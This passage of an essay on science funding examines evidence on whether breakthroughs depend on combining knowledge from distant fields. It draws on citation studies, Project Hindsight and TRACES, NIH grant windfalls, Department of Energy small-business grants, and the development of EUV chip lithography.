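If unusual combinations do have an advantage, could anyone have picked out the good ones beforehand? Feng Shi and James Evans came close to this question by trying to predict the combinations themselves in *Science and Technology Advance through Surprise* (2019) and its revised version, *Surprising combinations of research contents and contexts are related to impact* (2023). They used nearly 20 million biomedical papers, 540,000 physics papers and 6.5 million United States patents.

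Shi and Evans's model maps keywords in many dimensions, placing those that tend to occur in the same papers close together. It gives a new combination a high probability if its keywords are close to each other and in common use. A second map does the same for the journals that papers cite (or, for patents, broad classes of technology). Shi and Evans fitted the maps to papers from past years and tested them on the following year. Each trial compared a combination from a real paper with a random one of the same size. The real combination of keywords had the higher probability in 98 per cent of trials in biomedicine, 97 per cent in physics and 95 per cent in patents. For combinations of journals or technology classes, the figures were 99, 88 and 83 per cent.

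These figures show that the model is impressively good at telling real combinations from random ones, but this is fairly easy because most random combinations are absurd. They don't show that it could have predicted next year's papers. Suppose a million combinations are possible and 100 of them will appear next year. A model that accepts 90 per cent of the real ones and only 5 per cent of the others would list 90 real combinations and about 50,000 false ones. The result does support the weaker claim that researchers mostly move to combinations near those they have already made.

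Successful papers were disproportionately those the model had rated as improbable. Shi and Evans defined hits as the 10 per cent most cited papers published each year. In biomedicine, papers with the most surprising keywords were twice as likely as a random paper to be hits, and those with the most surprising sets of journals were four times as likely. Nearly half of the papers that were most surprising in both ways became hits. One of these hits, which has more than 16,000 citations, described a family of dyes, including Fura-2, that glow when they bind to calcium. The advantage was smaller for patents, the most surprising of which were twice as likely to be hits.

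In the 2019 version, Shi and Evans wrote that improbability predicts up to half of outsized success in biomedicine. The most surprising papers could still account for very few of the hits. Shi and Evans sorted papers into 30 equal groups by each of two kinds of surprise, which makes 900 cells. Because the two kinds are almost uncorrelated, the top cell, which holds the papers most surprising in both ways, contains roughly one paper in 900. If half the papers in it are hits, and a tenth of all papers are hits, the top cell accounts for only about one hit in 180.

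Shi and Evans also compared three sources of surprise, which were scientists with unusual careers, teams with unusual mixtures of backgrounds, and "expeditions", in which researchers use a method from their own field to publish a solution to a problem in a distant one. In biomedicine, the most surprising expeditions were 3.5 times as likely as a random paper to be hits, a stronger association than for unusual careers or teams. The association for expeditions was even stronger in physics, but they found no significant association for patents, perhaps because inventors routinely search widely.

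Hollerith similarly had a definite problem from the census and found part of the answer on a train. If expeditions cause the success, a funder who can state a problem clearly might do well to advertise it in remote fields, without guessing which of them holds the answer. Shi and Evans call for experiments to test whether the relationship is causal.

### Counting the projects that failed

The studies of papers so far mostly show that hits are more likely than other papers to be unusual. A planner needs to know how often unusual work becomes a hit, and the published record is a poor guide to this because it omits projects that never led to a paper. Suppose 1,000 conventional projects lead to 500 papers, a tenth of which become hits, while 1,000 unusual projects lead to only 50 papers, half of which become hits. The unusual papers would be five times as likely to be hits, but the unusual projects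 would produce only 25 hits, compared with 50 from the conventional projects.

Nobody knows what proportion of unusual combinations succeed. Shi and Evans had only papers that had passed peer review, and they suspect that surprising papers do better partly because novel work must first survive scepticism. The 2019 version of their paper warned that deliberately searching for surprising combinations would greatly lower the rate of success, since a vast number of them are nonsensical or doomed. Foster and colleagues (2015), whom Wagner and colleagues quote, studied research strategies in biomedicine and concluded that the extra rewards of risky work do not make up for the danger of failing to publish.

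Grant reviewers may make the bias worse. According to several studies that Ke and colleagues review, they give novel proposals lower ratings. If so, published unusual work has passed stricter selection than other published work, which may explain part of its success. Funders who relaxed their standards for novel proposals would get more unusual projects, but probably weaker ones on average.

Burke's histories had the same weakness. The large data sets are better in one respect, because they include the papers that hardly anyone cited. But we still can't use them to estimate how many attempts at a distant combination it takes to produce one good paper. Critics of targeting need such an estimate to argue that a concentrated programme would lose more by neglecting remote fields than it would gain by focusing.

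### New topics from narrow fields

The most direct evidence against the distance premise is a 2015 study of patents by Sarah Kaplan and Keyvan Vakili. They used a statistical method to identify topics from the words in patents, then looked for the patents in which a new topic began. Ke reports that these patents tended to come from local search, meaning work within a narrow area. However, broader combinations and novelty were both associated with greater economic value.

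Starting a new topic is arguably closer to a breakthrough than collecting citations is, because a breakthrough has to open further advances. Narrow work might start new topics because a specialist who knows exactly how a material should behave is more likely to notice when it behaves differently. If the finding that narrow work does this holds generally, concentrating people on one technology could produce some of the new directions that critics expect only from elsewhere. But a patent that starts a topic is not necessarily a breakthrough, because the topic may remain small.

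*Triadic Novelty* (Ai, Steinberg and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar distinction between kinds of novelty in 41,623 papers on philanthropy and nonprofit organisations. It maps topics as a network, in which two topics are linked if an article has combined them, and distinguishes papers that add a topic, link distant topics or strengthen a weak link. Linking topics that had no connection at all was associated with about 1.7 times as many citations over five years as making no new link. Strengthening weak links was also associated with some gain in citations. Adding a topic showed no clear gain, except perhaps when other researchers took the topic up.

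Results from one small field in the social sciences aren't conclusive, and five years is a short time for a new topic to catch on. Still, the two studies together suggest a bias in the rest of the evidence. If researchers get more citations for linking distant topics but not for starting new ones, then studies that identify breakthroughs by citations will overstate the importance of distant combinations.

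The evidence from Nobel Prizes is mixed. Shi and Evans found that prize-winning papers in medicine combined very surprising keywords but drew on less surprising sets of journals than average. They put ideas together for the first time, but the ideas came from fields whose researchers already read each other's work. Shi and Evans think prize committees undervalue work that crosses disciplines. It is also possible that many of the deepest advances come from new combinations within a field, in which case surprising combinations matter but the ideas don't have to come from distant fields.

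### What references and citations leave out

Fontana and colleagues (2020) question whether the usual measures capture novelty at all. They have good reason to, because a rare pair of journals is not necessarily new and may be rare only because the journals belong to different disciplines. According to Wagner and colleagues, Boyack and Klavans (2014) repeated Uzzi and colleagues' study with another database and obtained similar results, but found that differences between disciplines affected the results. Ke and colleagues report that 52 per cent of chemistry papers in the 2010s had an unusual tail, a much larger share than in economics or sociology. Chemistry borders on many other sciences, so its ordinary work may look unusual by this measure.

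Differences in citation rates between fields can also distort comparisons of impact. *Long-Distance Interdisciplinarity Leads to Higher Scientific Impact* cites an earlier study of Dutch physicists, in which interdisciplinary programmes had less impact than programmes at the core of physics. The gap narrowed when the researchers used relative measures of impact instead of raw citation counts.

Scientists also choose references partly to present their work to readers, so a reference list may not show everything the work drew on. Uzzi and colleagues mention that Newton set out his laws of gravitation in accepted geometry, although he had used his new calculus to develop them. Counting his sources would have missed the most original component. Modern scientists do something similar when they cite journals close to the one they are writing for. Shi and Evans found that they cite these journals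 far more heavily than distant ones. The measures may therefore miss some distant components, which would make the distance premise look weaker than it is.

Citations from patents have their own faults. In interviews that Ke describes, Belgian inventors said that about half the scientific papers cited in their patents were unimportant or only background. Thirty per cent of the patents that science had inspired cited no scientific papers.

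*New Directions in Science Emerge from Disconnection and Discord* (Lin, Evans and Wu, 2021) used a disruption score, rather than a citation count, to estimate whether a paper replaced the work before it. If 60 later papers cite a paper but none of its references, 20 cite both, and 20 cite only the references, the score is (60 − 20)/100 = 0.4. A score above zero suggests that the paper began a new direction, and a score below zero that it developed an old one. Scores took ten years or more to settle. Among highly unusual papers, 61 per cent scored above zero, compared with 36 per cent of conventional ones. Over all papers, however, the correlation between conventionality and disruption was only −0.05. Part of the link may also come from how the score is calculated, since later authors have less reason to cite references scattered over several fields.

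Two famous biology papers illustrate the difference. James Watson and Francis Crick's 1953 paper on the structure of DNA cited journals as far apart as the *Journal of Geophysical Research* and the *Journal of Chemical Physics*, and its disruption score is 0.96. David Baltimore's 1970 paper on an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA drew on ordinary biology journals, and its score is −0.47. Baltimore's work was a major advance by most standards, but Howard Temin, also working from nearby material, reported the same discovery in the same issue of *Nature*, and the two shared a Nobel Prize five years later. A funder who had concentrated money on that part of biology in 1969 would have been well placed to get the result.

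### Papers ahead of their time

In *China leads scientific trends; the West launches new ones*, Lockhart, Sourati and colleagues (2026) measure whether science later moved toward a paper's combination of concepts, rather than counting citations. They call a paper prescient if its combination was very improbable when it appeared and later became routine. They contrast such papers with work in emerging areas, where concepts are already visibly drawing together. Once two concepts come close enough on their map, the chance that new papers will combine them rises by more than 800 per cent.

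Lockhart and colleagues studied tens of millions of papers published since 1990 and found that China has led in emerging areas for about a decade. Its scientists appear in nearly three times as many of these areas as American scientists do. The United States, Britain and the rest of Europe publish more prescient papers in proportion to their output, especially papers that draw on unusual sets of journals. The researchers infer that central coordination and large teams help a country lead in emerging areas, while leading in prescient work requires support for curiosity, interdisciplinary training and a tolerance for failure.

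If they are right, concentrated effort works best after a convergence has begun and may do little to start one. But countries differ in much besides how they organise research, and the rankings depend on the measure. Ke and colleagues found that from 1990 to 2019 China produced 31 per cent more than its proportionate share of papers that added unusual pairs to a conventional base, the largest surplus of any country they compared. The surplus came mainly from materials science, chemistry and computer science. Ke and colleagues counted combinations that were unusual on publication, whether or not later researchers used them, which may explain part of the disagreement.

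It is also unclear whether a prescient paper changed the course of science or came before a change that would have happened anyway. Planners can see emerging areas while there is still time to fund them, but nobody can identify a prescient paper until other researchers have made its combination common.

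## Where useful knowledge comes from: tracing inventions back and grants forward

A reference list doesn't show which sources the work needed. Some researchers have tested the distance premise another way, by following useful knowledge from one field to another. They either start from a finished invention and look for the research behind it, or start from a research grant and look for the inventions that used it. The two best-known studies that traced inventions back to research, both American and from the 1960s, had nearly opposite results.

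### Twenty weapon systems

In 1965 the US Department of Defense set out to learn what it was getting for its research money. Teams of engineers and scientists examined twenty military systems, including the Polaris and Minuteman missiles, a torpedo, a night-vision scope and a cargo aircraft. According to *Project Hindsight* (1969), the final report from the Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, each team compared its system with an older one that did roughly the same job and listed the science and technology that only the newer one used. The team then traced each item back to *events*, meaning occasions when somebody had a new idea and first tested it. The teams spent about three months on each system, concentrated on work done after the Second World War, and documented 710 events.

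They classed 91 per cent of the events as technology and 9 per cent as science. They credited undirected science, meaning research intended to extend knowledge rather than solve an assigned problem, with 0.3 per cent, or about two of the 710 events. In 61 per cent of the events, the people doing the work already had a particular system's requirements in mind. Between 1946 and 1963 the department spent about $10 billion on science and technology, while industry and other federal agencies spent about $6 billion in the same areas. If useful knowledge had been proportional to spending, nearly 40 per cent of it would have come from outside the department's programmes, but only about 5 per cent did.

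This is weaker evidence against the distance premise than it looks, because the department's programmes were broad. The department knew what it wanted, paid for research toward it, and got nearly all its new components from work it had supported. But in 1965 about 26 per cent of the country's scientists and engineers worked for it, directly or indirectly, so a component could come from a remote field and still be funded by the department. Sandberg's point about size applies here, since an organisation that large already contains many of the specialists it may turn out to need.

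The science used in the most systems fell into four groups: information theory, inertial guidance, rocket engines and propellants, and transistors. Most of this research was independent of any particular weapon, but the people guiding it knew in detail what problems the designers faced. Other important contributions came from people who were not recognised experts. In a sample of these cases, the researcher had typically disagreed with colleagues about which approach would work, moved away and found new funding. Raymond Isenson, the army colonel who directed the project, concluded that every field needs several sources of funding. A funder could follow that advice and still concentrate on one goal, as long as no single office decided which approaches to support.

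In an article also called *Project Hindsight* (1967), Sherwin and Isenson reported that newer systems were better largely because many innovations worked together, and that only 10 per cent of these innovations had existed when engineers designed the older system. For most systems the teams found 100 to 150 contributions. This fits the combination premise well but the idea of a *decisive* component less well, because an improvement that depends on a hundred advances seldom owes most of its value to one of them.

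The teams also found evidence for the foresight premise. Before work began on the Lance missile, the Bullpup missile and the C-141 cargo aircraft, planners had assurances that all the necessary knowledge was in hand, but the dates of the events show that it was not. About 41 per cent of the events behind Lance came after its development had started, as did 60 per cent of those behind the Minuteman II missile. Engineers had extrapolated too optimistically from experience. Both missiles still worked, because the programmes could pay for the missing research as the need became clear. The study covered twenty completed systems, so it can't show how many other programmes failed because nobody found the knowledge they lacked.

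### Why TRACES found the opposite

Before the results were published, the National Science Foundation and the federal Office of Science and Technology expressed concern about a draft that described the contribution of recent undirected science as "very small", according to IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2019). The published version said instead that science had contributed most when the effort was oriented toward a purpose. President Lyndon Johnson was more receptive. According to *From Bedside to Bench* (Grant, Green and Mason, 2003), he said in 1966 that a great deal of basic research had been done and that it was time to "zero in on the targets".

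The National Science Foundation, which pays for much of the country's basic research, commissioned its own study, *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science* (1968), known as TRACES. It covered five civilian innovations, including the contraceptive pill, the videotape recorder and the electron microscope. The researchers looked much further back than the Hindsight teams had, and classed about 70 per cent of the key events as research without a mission, close to what the Defense Department called undirected science.

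Each sponsor got an answer that suited it, but how far back each study looked is enough to produce much of the difference, even if nobody cheated. The Hindsight teams found that basic research on an assigned problem took about nine years to reach a weapon system, while some undirected research took twenty years or more. Suppose an invention of 1960 depended on 100 events, of which 60 were directed work from the 1950s and 40 were undirected research from the 1930s. A team that searches back to 1945 will find only the 60 directed events and conclude that undirected research contributed nothing, while a team that searches back to 1900 will find all 100 and put the undirected share at 40 per cent.

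Extending the search further back raises the share again, and eventually it must, because no physicist in 1860 could have been trying to build a videotape recorder. A search that goes back far enough will therefore always trace most of an invention to people who were not aiming at it, however well targeted its last thirty years were.

The choice of cases also widened the gap between the results. The Hindsight systems were all upgrades, such as Minuteman II from Minuteman I, and the teams counted only what was new in the later version. This excluded any science that both versions used, including Newton's mechanics and Maxwell's equations. The electron microscope and the contraceptive pill had no close predecessors, so much less science was excluded. The Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering acknowledged in its report that people who knew nothing of wave mechanics or the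 behaviour of electrons in solids could hardly have invented the transistor. It also suggested that undirected science reaches weapons mainly through the education of engineers, which a count of events leaves out.

The two studies are compatible. A funder with a ten-year deadline can do what the Defense Department did, paying for directed work and taking the older science from textbooks for free. The project then still uses components from undirected research, but its budget doesn't include them. The critics' conclusion about starvation fails in this situation because the distant components already exist. If every funder did this for thirty years, the stock of undirected science would stop growing, and later projects would have less to draw on.

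However, neither study measured the distance between fields. Research done without a mission may be in the same field as the invention that later uses it, and an engineer with a clear mission may borrow from botany. TRACES is better evidence that researchers seldom foresee the uses of their work than that useful work comes from unrelated fields.

### Medical advances and a failed replication

Julius Comroe and Robert Dripps doubted that lessons from weapons applied to medicine. In *Scientific Basis for the Support of Biomedical Science* (1976), they worked with experts to identify the key articles behind the ten most important clinical advances in heart and lung medicine. They judged that 41 per cent of these articles were not clinically oriented when written, and that 62 per cent reported basic research.

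If 62 per cent of the articles were basic and only 41 per cent lacked a clinical orientation, then at least 21 per cent were both basic and clinically oriented, meaning they reported research on fundamental mechanisms done with patients in mind. The lower figure is the relevant one for the distance premise, and even that is generous to it, since research on how lungs exchange gases is close to lung medicine whether or not the article mentions a disease.

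In 1987 Richard Smith, an editor at the *British Medical Journal*, called the study unscientific and asked for bigger and better ones. In response, Grant and colleagues tried to reconstruct its procedure for neonatal intensive care. They found it unworkable and concluded that the study as reported was not repeatable, reliable or valid. Instead, they surveyed specialists to choose five of the most important advances in newborn care, and used publication databases to classify the work behind them. After a lag of about 17 years, between 2 and 21 per cent of that work was basic.

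That range is no more reliable as a general estimate than the 62 per cent it was meant to check. Grant and colleagues warn against making too much of it, because the results depend on how a database search defines a subject and on what counts as basic research. Neonatal care may also differ from heart surgery. And a lag of 17 years is shorter than the time some undirected research took to contribute to a weapon, so the look-back may again have been too short.

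The older figure was still influential. Grant and colleagues observe that people often cited Comroe and Dripps's arguments in support of basic research. Basic research's share of British research councils' civil spending rose from 42 per cent in 1991–92 to 61 per cent in 1998–99, though Grant and colleagues don't claim that the arguments caused the increase. Nobody should have based a budget on the 62 per cent figure, because a change of method can reduce it to somewhere between 2 and 21 per cent.

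All four studies, like Burke's histories, begin with successes, so they can't show how often research in a remote field leads to anything.

### Starting from the grant

Estimating that requires starting with the research and including the projects that led nowhere. Li, Azoulay and Sampat (2017), in *The Applied Value of Public Investments in Biomedical Research*, did this for 365,380 grants that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of biomedical research, awarded between 1980 and 2007. They looked for direct links, where a patent acknowledges the grant, usually because the funded scientists made the invention themselves. They also looked for indirect links, where a company's patent cites an article that came out of the grant.

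Only 8.4 per cent of the grants had a direct link to a patent, but 31 per cent had an indirect one. For patents on approved drugs, the figures were less than 1 per cent and about 5 per cent. Most industrial use of the research was therefore by people who had not received the grants. *NIH funding for patents that contribute to market exclusivity of drugs* (2023) similarly reports that very little of the NIH funding that contributed to drugs approved from 2010 to 2019 led to patents protecting them from competition.

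Li and colleagues also compared grants by how closely they were aimed at an application. Companies' patents cited research from 35 per cent of the grants that concerned a disease and from 30 per cent of those that did not. Whether the research concerned patients made almost no difference. Even when research on simple organisms did not concern a disease, patents were almost as likely to cite it as they were to cite research on more complex animals.

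About a quarter of the grants answered a request for applications, which the NIH typically issues to direct research at a particular disease or problem. Scientists proposed the rest on their own initiative. Patents cited the two groups at similar rates, although the solicited grants led to slightly more approved drugs. So asking for research on a chosen problem didn't reduce the chance that industry would use the results, or greatly increase it.

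Differences between diseases were much larger. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues (2019) report in *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting* that, about 15 years after funding, patents had cited research from more than 60 per cent of the grants in allergy and infectious diseases but only 20 per cent of those in mental health. They caution that the gap reflects how easy it is to invent things in each area as well as how well the money was spent. Still, it suggests that a planner who wants patents should think more about which problems to fund than about the balance of basic and applied work.

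Citations are weak evidence that an invention needed the cited research, as the interviews with Belgian inventors showed, and a company might have made the same invention without the grant. The NIH may also give more money to areas where companies are about to invent things anyway. To separate the effect of the money from the promise of the field, researchers need to study grants that depended on luck.

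### Luck at the funding cutoff

Azoulay and colleagues found such luck in the NIH's rules. The agency has 27 institutes and centres, most of which cover a disease or a part of the body. About 180 separate committees judge the applications. Each committee is responsible for a scientific topic, such as cell signalling, and sees applications on many diseases, which it scores and ranks against each other. Each institute then has to fund its applications in order of their committee ranks until its money runs out. An application's place in the queue therefore depends partly on which competitors its committee happened to see, and close to the cutoff this can decide whether it gets funded.

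The researchers treated each combination of a disease, a scientific topic and a year as a research area, and measured how lucky each area had been. In their simplified example, every grant is worth $2 million, and the cancer institute has ten applications close to its cutoff, five on cell signalling and five on tumour physiology. Five of the ten are funded, so by chance each topic would get an average of 2.5 grants, or $5 million. Cell signalling gets two grants and tumour physiology three, although their applications have the same average scores and ranks. The difference between the actual and expected funding is the area's *windfall*, which is minus $1 million for cell signalling and plus $1 million for tumour physiology. The actual analysis used the 25 applications on either side of each cutoff. An area's windfall in one year was unrelated to its windfalls in the years before and after,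 as it should be if windfalls are luck.

They then asked whether lucky areas went on to have more patents. They counted every company patent that drew on similar research, whether or not it cited NIH-funded research, because the total would not rise if grants merely replaced research that companies would have paid for. An extra $10 million for an area led to 2.7 more patents. The standard error was 1.4, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about zero to a little over five. A simpler comparison that did not use the windfalls gave 3.6.

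Over half of the extra patents arose outside the disease area that received the money. When Azoulay and colleagues estimated the two groups separately, $10 million produced 1.4 patents in the funded disease area and 2.2 in others. These add up to more than the overall estimate of 2.7, so they aren't exact shares. But earlier studies evidently missed about half of what the money produced, because they looked for results only in the disease that a grant was meant for.

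In most cases, this knowledge probably did not travel very far. Azoulay and colleagues give the example of a cancer grant for research on cell division in frog embryos, which may also help people who study ageing or the regrowth of tissue, because all three depend on the same biology. The average linked patent drew on research from seven of the 17 institutes in the study, which suggests that the boundaries between diseases matter more for administration than for biology. The result is good evidence that money for one purpose often serves another, but not that cancer researchers need components from fields as distant as weaving.

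The same data allow a small test of foresight. Among funded applications close to the cutoff, those with better ranks did not produce noticeably more articles or patents. But an earlier study of all funded grants found that better scores went with better results. Reviewers can apparently tell strong proposals from weak ones but can't make fine distinctions near the cutoff. That fits the weak reading of the foresight premise, in which a planner can narrow the options without being able to pick the best one.

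There was also no sign that the extra money drew private investment away from other research areas, which would be the first step toward starving them, as critics predict. But the average area received about $41 million, only part of which came from the windfalls. A programme thousands of times larger might bid up scientists' wages, which these grants did not.

### The price of a chosen technology

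Drug research may be unusual because so many diseases share the same biology. Energy technology provides a different test. The US Department of Energy chooses its topics more openly, announcing about 60 a year through the Small Business Innovation Research programme and inviting small firms to propose projects on them. Myers, Lanahan and Johnson (2025), in *Small Business Innovation Applied to National Needs*, contrast this with a tax credit for research, which rewards almost any technical work and doesn't require the government to know which ideas are good. They argue that the grants make sense when an agency knows of a specific need that the market neglects, such as a lighter robotic arm for spacecraft. Like Billings at the census, the agency says what the invention should do and lets the inventor work out how.

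Kyle Myers and Lauren Lanahan used another source of chance variation to look for the effects of these grants. Some states automatically top up the federal grants that their firms win, mostly for reasons unrelated to the quality of the projects. Two technologies may therefore receive the same amount from the Department of Energy, but one gets extra money because more of its winners happen to be in states that top up grants. To find out where the money had an effect, they compared the words in each topic announcement with the words in patents of every technological class. This let them detect a benefit even when the later inventor had cited nobody.

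In *Estimating Spillovers from Publicly Funded R&D*, Myers and Lanahan (2022) estimate that for every patent by a firm with a grant, other inventors produce three more. Sixty per cent of these spillovers occur within the United States. Many are in technologies substantially different from those the grants were meant for, and this difference is a more direct measure of the distance between a grant's aim and its results than a change of disease.

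The National Academies' *Technical Appendix to Chapter 5*, part of a 2020 review of the programme, contains an earlier version of the analysis. It gives the cost of producing one additional patent under several ways of counting. A strict count includes only patents in classes whose wording closely matches the topic of the grant, while a loose count also includes those with a medium or weak match.

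| Whose patents count | Strict match | Strict or medium match | Any match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms with grants only | $3.52 million | $1.27 million | $1.05 million |
| All inventors in the United States | $2.31 million | $0.45 million | $0.30 million |

If we count patents by all American inventors, a patent in the chosen technology costs nearly eight times as much as a patent with any match to it. The estimates are rough, but the ratio is still about 3.5 if we use the lowest plausible cost for the first group and the highest for the second. An extra $10 million would yield about 34 patents, about four of them close to the target.

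The same grants produced both figures. The four patents are, roughly, among the 34, and the other 30 are by-products of aiming at the four, so the government did not lose 30 patents by choosing a target. The price is high only for a funder who regards the by-products as worthless. A funder who needs a better battery and has no use for anything else should expect to pay for about eight patents to get one of the right kind, while one who would be glad of any useful invention pays about an eighth as much for each.

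Lanahan and Myers conclude that the government has to trade influence over the direction of invention against influence over its rate. The spillovers in the table illustrate this, because much of the benefit to others falls outside the technology that the department picked. Each patent by a firm with a grant brings about half a patent from other American inventors on the strict count, but 2.5 on the loose count.

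The grants also discouraged some inventors within the chosen technologies. Inventors outside the winners' states produced between 0.6 and 0.8 fewer patents for each patent by a firm with a grant, perhaps because they did not want to compete with a subsidised rival. Gains closer to the winners outweighed these losses, but the critics did not predict this kind of starvation, which affects the targeted field itself.

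### Spillovers for and against targeting

If each disease area sends half of its useful results elsewhere, then on average half of what each area uses must come from elsewhere. The grant studies therefore support a moderate form of the distance premise. Among neighbouring specialities, knowledge crosses boundaries about as often as it stays within them, which is surely often enough for a planner to take seriously. For remote fields, the best evidence here comes from the Department of Energy, but the published estimate of "many" does not distinguish between a battery patent that helps someone build an electric car and one that helps a surgeon.

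A planner can allow for spillovers between neighbouring fields without predicting any of them. The US National Cancer Institute, for example, also funds general cell biology, so it can gain some of the benefits that a narrower programme would miss. This approach is broader than betting on one technique, but it is still targeting. It works less well as the sources of useful knowledge become more distant, because the list of fields worth funding grows until it includes nearly all of science.

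Whether outward spillovers count for or against a programme depends on what its planners want. Patents in other technologies are at best a minor benefit to planners who want one particular device. But if the goal is faster progress in general, as it was for Yudkowsky, a patent in an unexpected technology is as good as one in the expected technology. *America's Seed Fund* (Cohen et al., 2026) counts the broader spillovers as well as the direct results among the achievements of the Department of Energy's grants. The figure of three outside patents for each inside one can therefore show either that the department missed its target or that it got four inventions for the money it spent to get one.

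The critics' conclusion about starvation seems weaker once we consider that a concentrated programme also supplies components to other fields, some of which may later contribute something useful in return. The net effect on progress depends on what the same money would have achieved if spread more widely, and none of the causal studies compares a concentrated programme with a dispersed one of equal cost. The closest comparison is Li and colleagues' finding that patents cite solicited and unsolicited grants at similar rates, which gives the critics little support.

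Patents may also be the wrong measure, because most are for minor inventions and the argument from unexpected combinations concerns breakthroughs. Azoulay and colleagues estimate that it takes almost $130 million of extra NIH funding to produce one more patent connected with a drug in late-stage trials or on the market. Few of those drugs are breakthroughs. Breakthroughs may draw on more remote fields than ordinary inventions do, or on closer ones.

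There is some evidence that publicly funded inventions are disproportionately important. *The Public Origins of American Innovation* (Gazzani, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) finds that patents funded by the government but owned by private organisations make up only about 2 per cent of American patents since the war, but account for roughly 20 per cent of medium-term fluctuations in productivity and economic growth. They are also accompanied by strong spillovers to business research and investment. This does not mean that they caused a fifth of growth, and public money pays for dispersed research as well as concentrated programmes. But much of that money, including the funding for the Cold War research that the Hindsight teams studied, went to agencies with definite goals of their own. If the spillovers from such work are this large, counting how often each agency reached its goal will understate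 what it contributed.

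## Problems that appear only during the work

Patents and grants record what projects produced but not where they got stuck, which is what the obstacle premise is about. How badly a problem damages a plan depends on when people notice it and who can solve it.

Some problems are obvious from the start, although nobody knows the solution. Edison knew that an electric lamp needed a durable filament before he found one. Other problems appear only during the work. Sometimes the people already on the project can solve them, as Hollerith did when he replaced paper strips with cards. Others require expertise from another field. The Manhattan Project found that its plutonium would not work in the bomb it had planned, and had to turn to experts on explosives.

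The critics' argument depends on many problems being like the plutonium one. A known problem, such as a missing filament, makes the finishing date uncertain, but planners can put people to work on it from the first day. It is also easier to show that nobody on a project foresaw a problem than that nobody could have. If a specialist outside the project already knew about it, the planners could have learned of it by asking more people.

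### The part that lags behind

The historian Thomas Hughes, who studied the growth of electric power, called the lagging part that holds back a whole technological system a *reverse salient*. In the American Heritage interview *We Get the Technology We Deserve*, he traced the term to a college lecture on Verdun, where the Germans pushed a bulge, or salient, into the French line and the French concentrated their forces on it. In Edison's lighting system the reverse salient was the filament, because the rest of the system could not develop until lamps lasted longer. Hughes preferred the term to "bottleneck", which he found too rigid for a front that advances unevenly and sometimes falls back. An inventor has to look at the whole system to find the lagging part, because it lags only in comparison with the others.

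Reverse salients, the parts of a system that lag behind and hold back the rest, attract effort. Generators, transformers, light bulbs and motors all presented hard problems, and according to *Thomas Hughes on electric power as a sociotechnical system* (2020), many inventors and businesses concentrated on them independently. They had good reason to, since a solution is worth most when the rest of the system is ready for it.

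A system can have a series of reverse salients from different fields. Dedehayir and Mäkinen (2008), in *Dynamics of reverse salience as technological performance gap*, cite a history of the plastic PVC. Manufacturers first found the material difficult to process and then had trouble with the quality of their products. The next problem was concern about the health of people exposed to factory waste, and the last was the discovery that vinyl chloride, the raw material, causes cancer. A chemist planning the industry could have expected the processing trouble, but probably not the cancer.

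Sometimes nobody can fix the lagging part within the existing system. Edison's direct-current networks could not deliver electricity cheaply over long distances. Dedehayir and Mäkinen recount that he tried a three-wire circuit, different generator arrangements, and storage batteries, which all helped but did not solve the problem. Alternating current solved it but required a different system. A funder committed to direct current would have improved the wrong technology, while one who had asked for cheap long-distance electricity by any means could have switched to alternating current.

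### Printing chips with extreme ultraviolet light

The machines that print the finest computer chips had problems of all these kinds. Chip makers print a circuit by projecting its pattern from a plate, called a mask, onto a silicon wafer with a light-sensitive coating, called a resist. Finer patterns need shorter wavelengths. Fomenkov, Hsu and van Es explain in *Extreme UV Keeps Pace with Moore's Law* that factories for years used light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres, which is much longer than the features they now want to print, so a single pattern came to require several masks and many passes. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, at 13.5 nanometres, makes some of those steps unnecessary.

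The mirrors were an obvious difficulty from the start. Hiroo Kinoshita had the idea of EUV printing in the mid-1980s at the Japanese telephone company NTT, when factories still used mercury lamps. According to *Hiroo Kinoshita*, a profile published by the optics society SPIE, one of the daunting problems was that no lenses or mirrors could focus X-rays for the purpose. Glass absorbs EUV light, and an ordinary mirror reflects hardly any of it. The solution was a mirror with dozens of thin alternating layers, each reflecting a little of the light in step with the others. Physicists were already developing such mirrors for X-ray instruments and telescopes, and American national laboratories later added techniques from missile defence, spy satellites and the Hubble Space Telescope.

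Even these mirrors reflect only about 70 per cent of the light. SPIE calculates that about 1.4 per cent is left after a dozen reflections (0.7¹² ≈ 0.014). Because the losses compound, raising reflectivity to just 72 per cent would deliver 40 per cent more light to the wafer.

The losses meant the light source had to be extremely bright. Laser Focus World's *EUV lithography has yet to find its way into the fab* (2013) describes the design the industry adopted. Pulses from a carbon dioxide laser strike droplets of tin, which then radiate 13.5-nanometre light in all directions, and a large mirror collects it. Researchers had such sources working by the mid-2000s, but for several years the output stayed at a few watts. In 2013 the Californian company Cymer reported more than 10 watts after adding a pulse that hit the tin just before the main one, but this was still far too little. According to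 Nanowerk (2014), the main obstacle to production was still the lack of a source strong enough for 100 to 125 wafers an hour. Planners had always known they would need a source, but they had badly underestimated how long it would take to make one bright enough.

Tin brought a new problem, *debris*, which settles on the collecting mirror and dims it. Earlier experimental sources had used xenon, a gas that leaves much less behind but also gives less light, so debris became serious only when engineers chose tin for its brightness. The remedy was largely chemical. Hydrogen in the chamber slows the flying tin and combines with it to form a gas that pumps can remove. Cymer was recruiting chemical engineers to work on the source by 2008, and physicists were still joining the work on debris in 2012. Of the four problems, this one comes closest to what critics have in mind, although the missing knowledge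 came from a nearby field, chemistry.

*Masks* were a familiar technology that became difficult again. Glass absorbs EUV light, so the mask has to be a mirror too, and a speck buried under its reflecting layers can spoil every chip it prints. The machine also works in a vacuum, where suction cannot hold anything in place, so engineers had to use electrostatic force. Specialists could deduce both requirements from the choice of wavelength, but not how many years it would take to make masks clean enough. In 2014, Nanowerk still listed mask defects and the sensitivity of the resist among the unsolved problems. Most of the progress came from better ways of depositing and inspecting thin films, which is work the chip industry already did.

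No single company had all the skills required. In 1997 Intel, with AMD and Motorola, set up EUV LLC, which paid three American national laboratories to develop the method under a $250 million agreement. According to *Making EUV*, the Dutch machine maker ASML's own history, ASML began its programme the same year and in 1998 formed a European consortium with the German lens maker Zeiss and Oxford Instruments, a supplier of X-ray sources. The consortium joined forces with the American group in 1999, while Japan ran its own programmes. ASML later bought Cymer. Laser Focus World's *EUV lithography revisited* credits an alliance of ASML, Zeiss and Trumpf, a German company better known for lasers that cut sheet metal, with solving the major technical problems.

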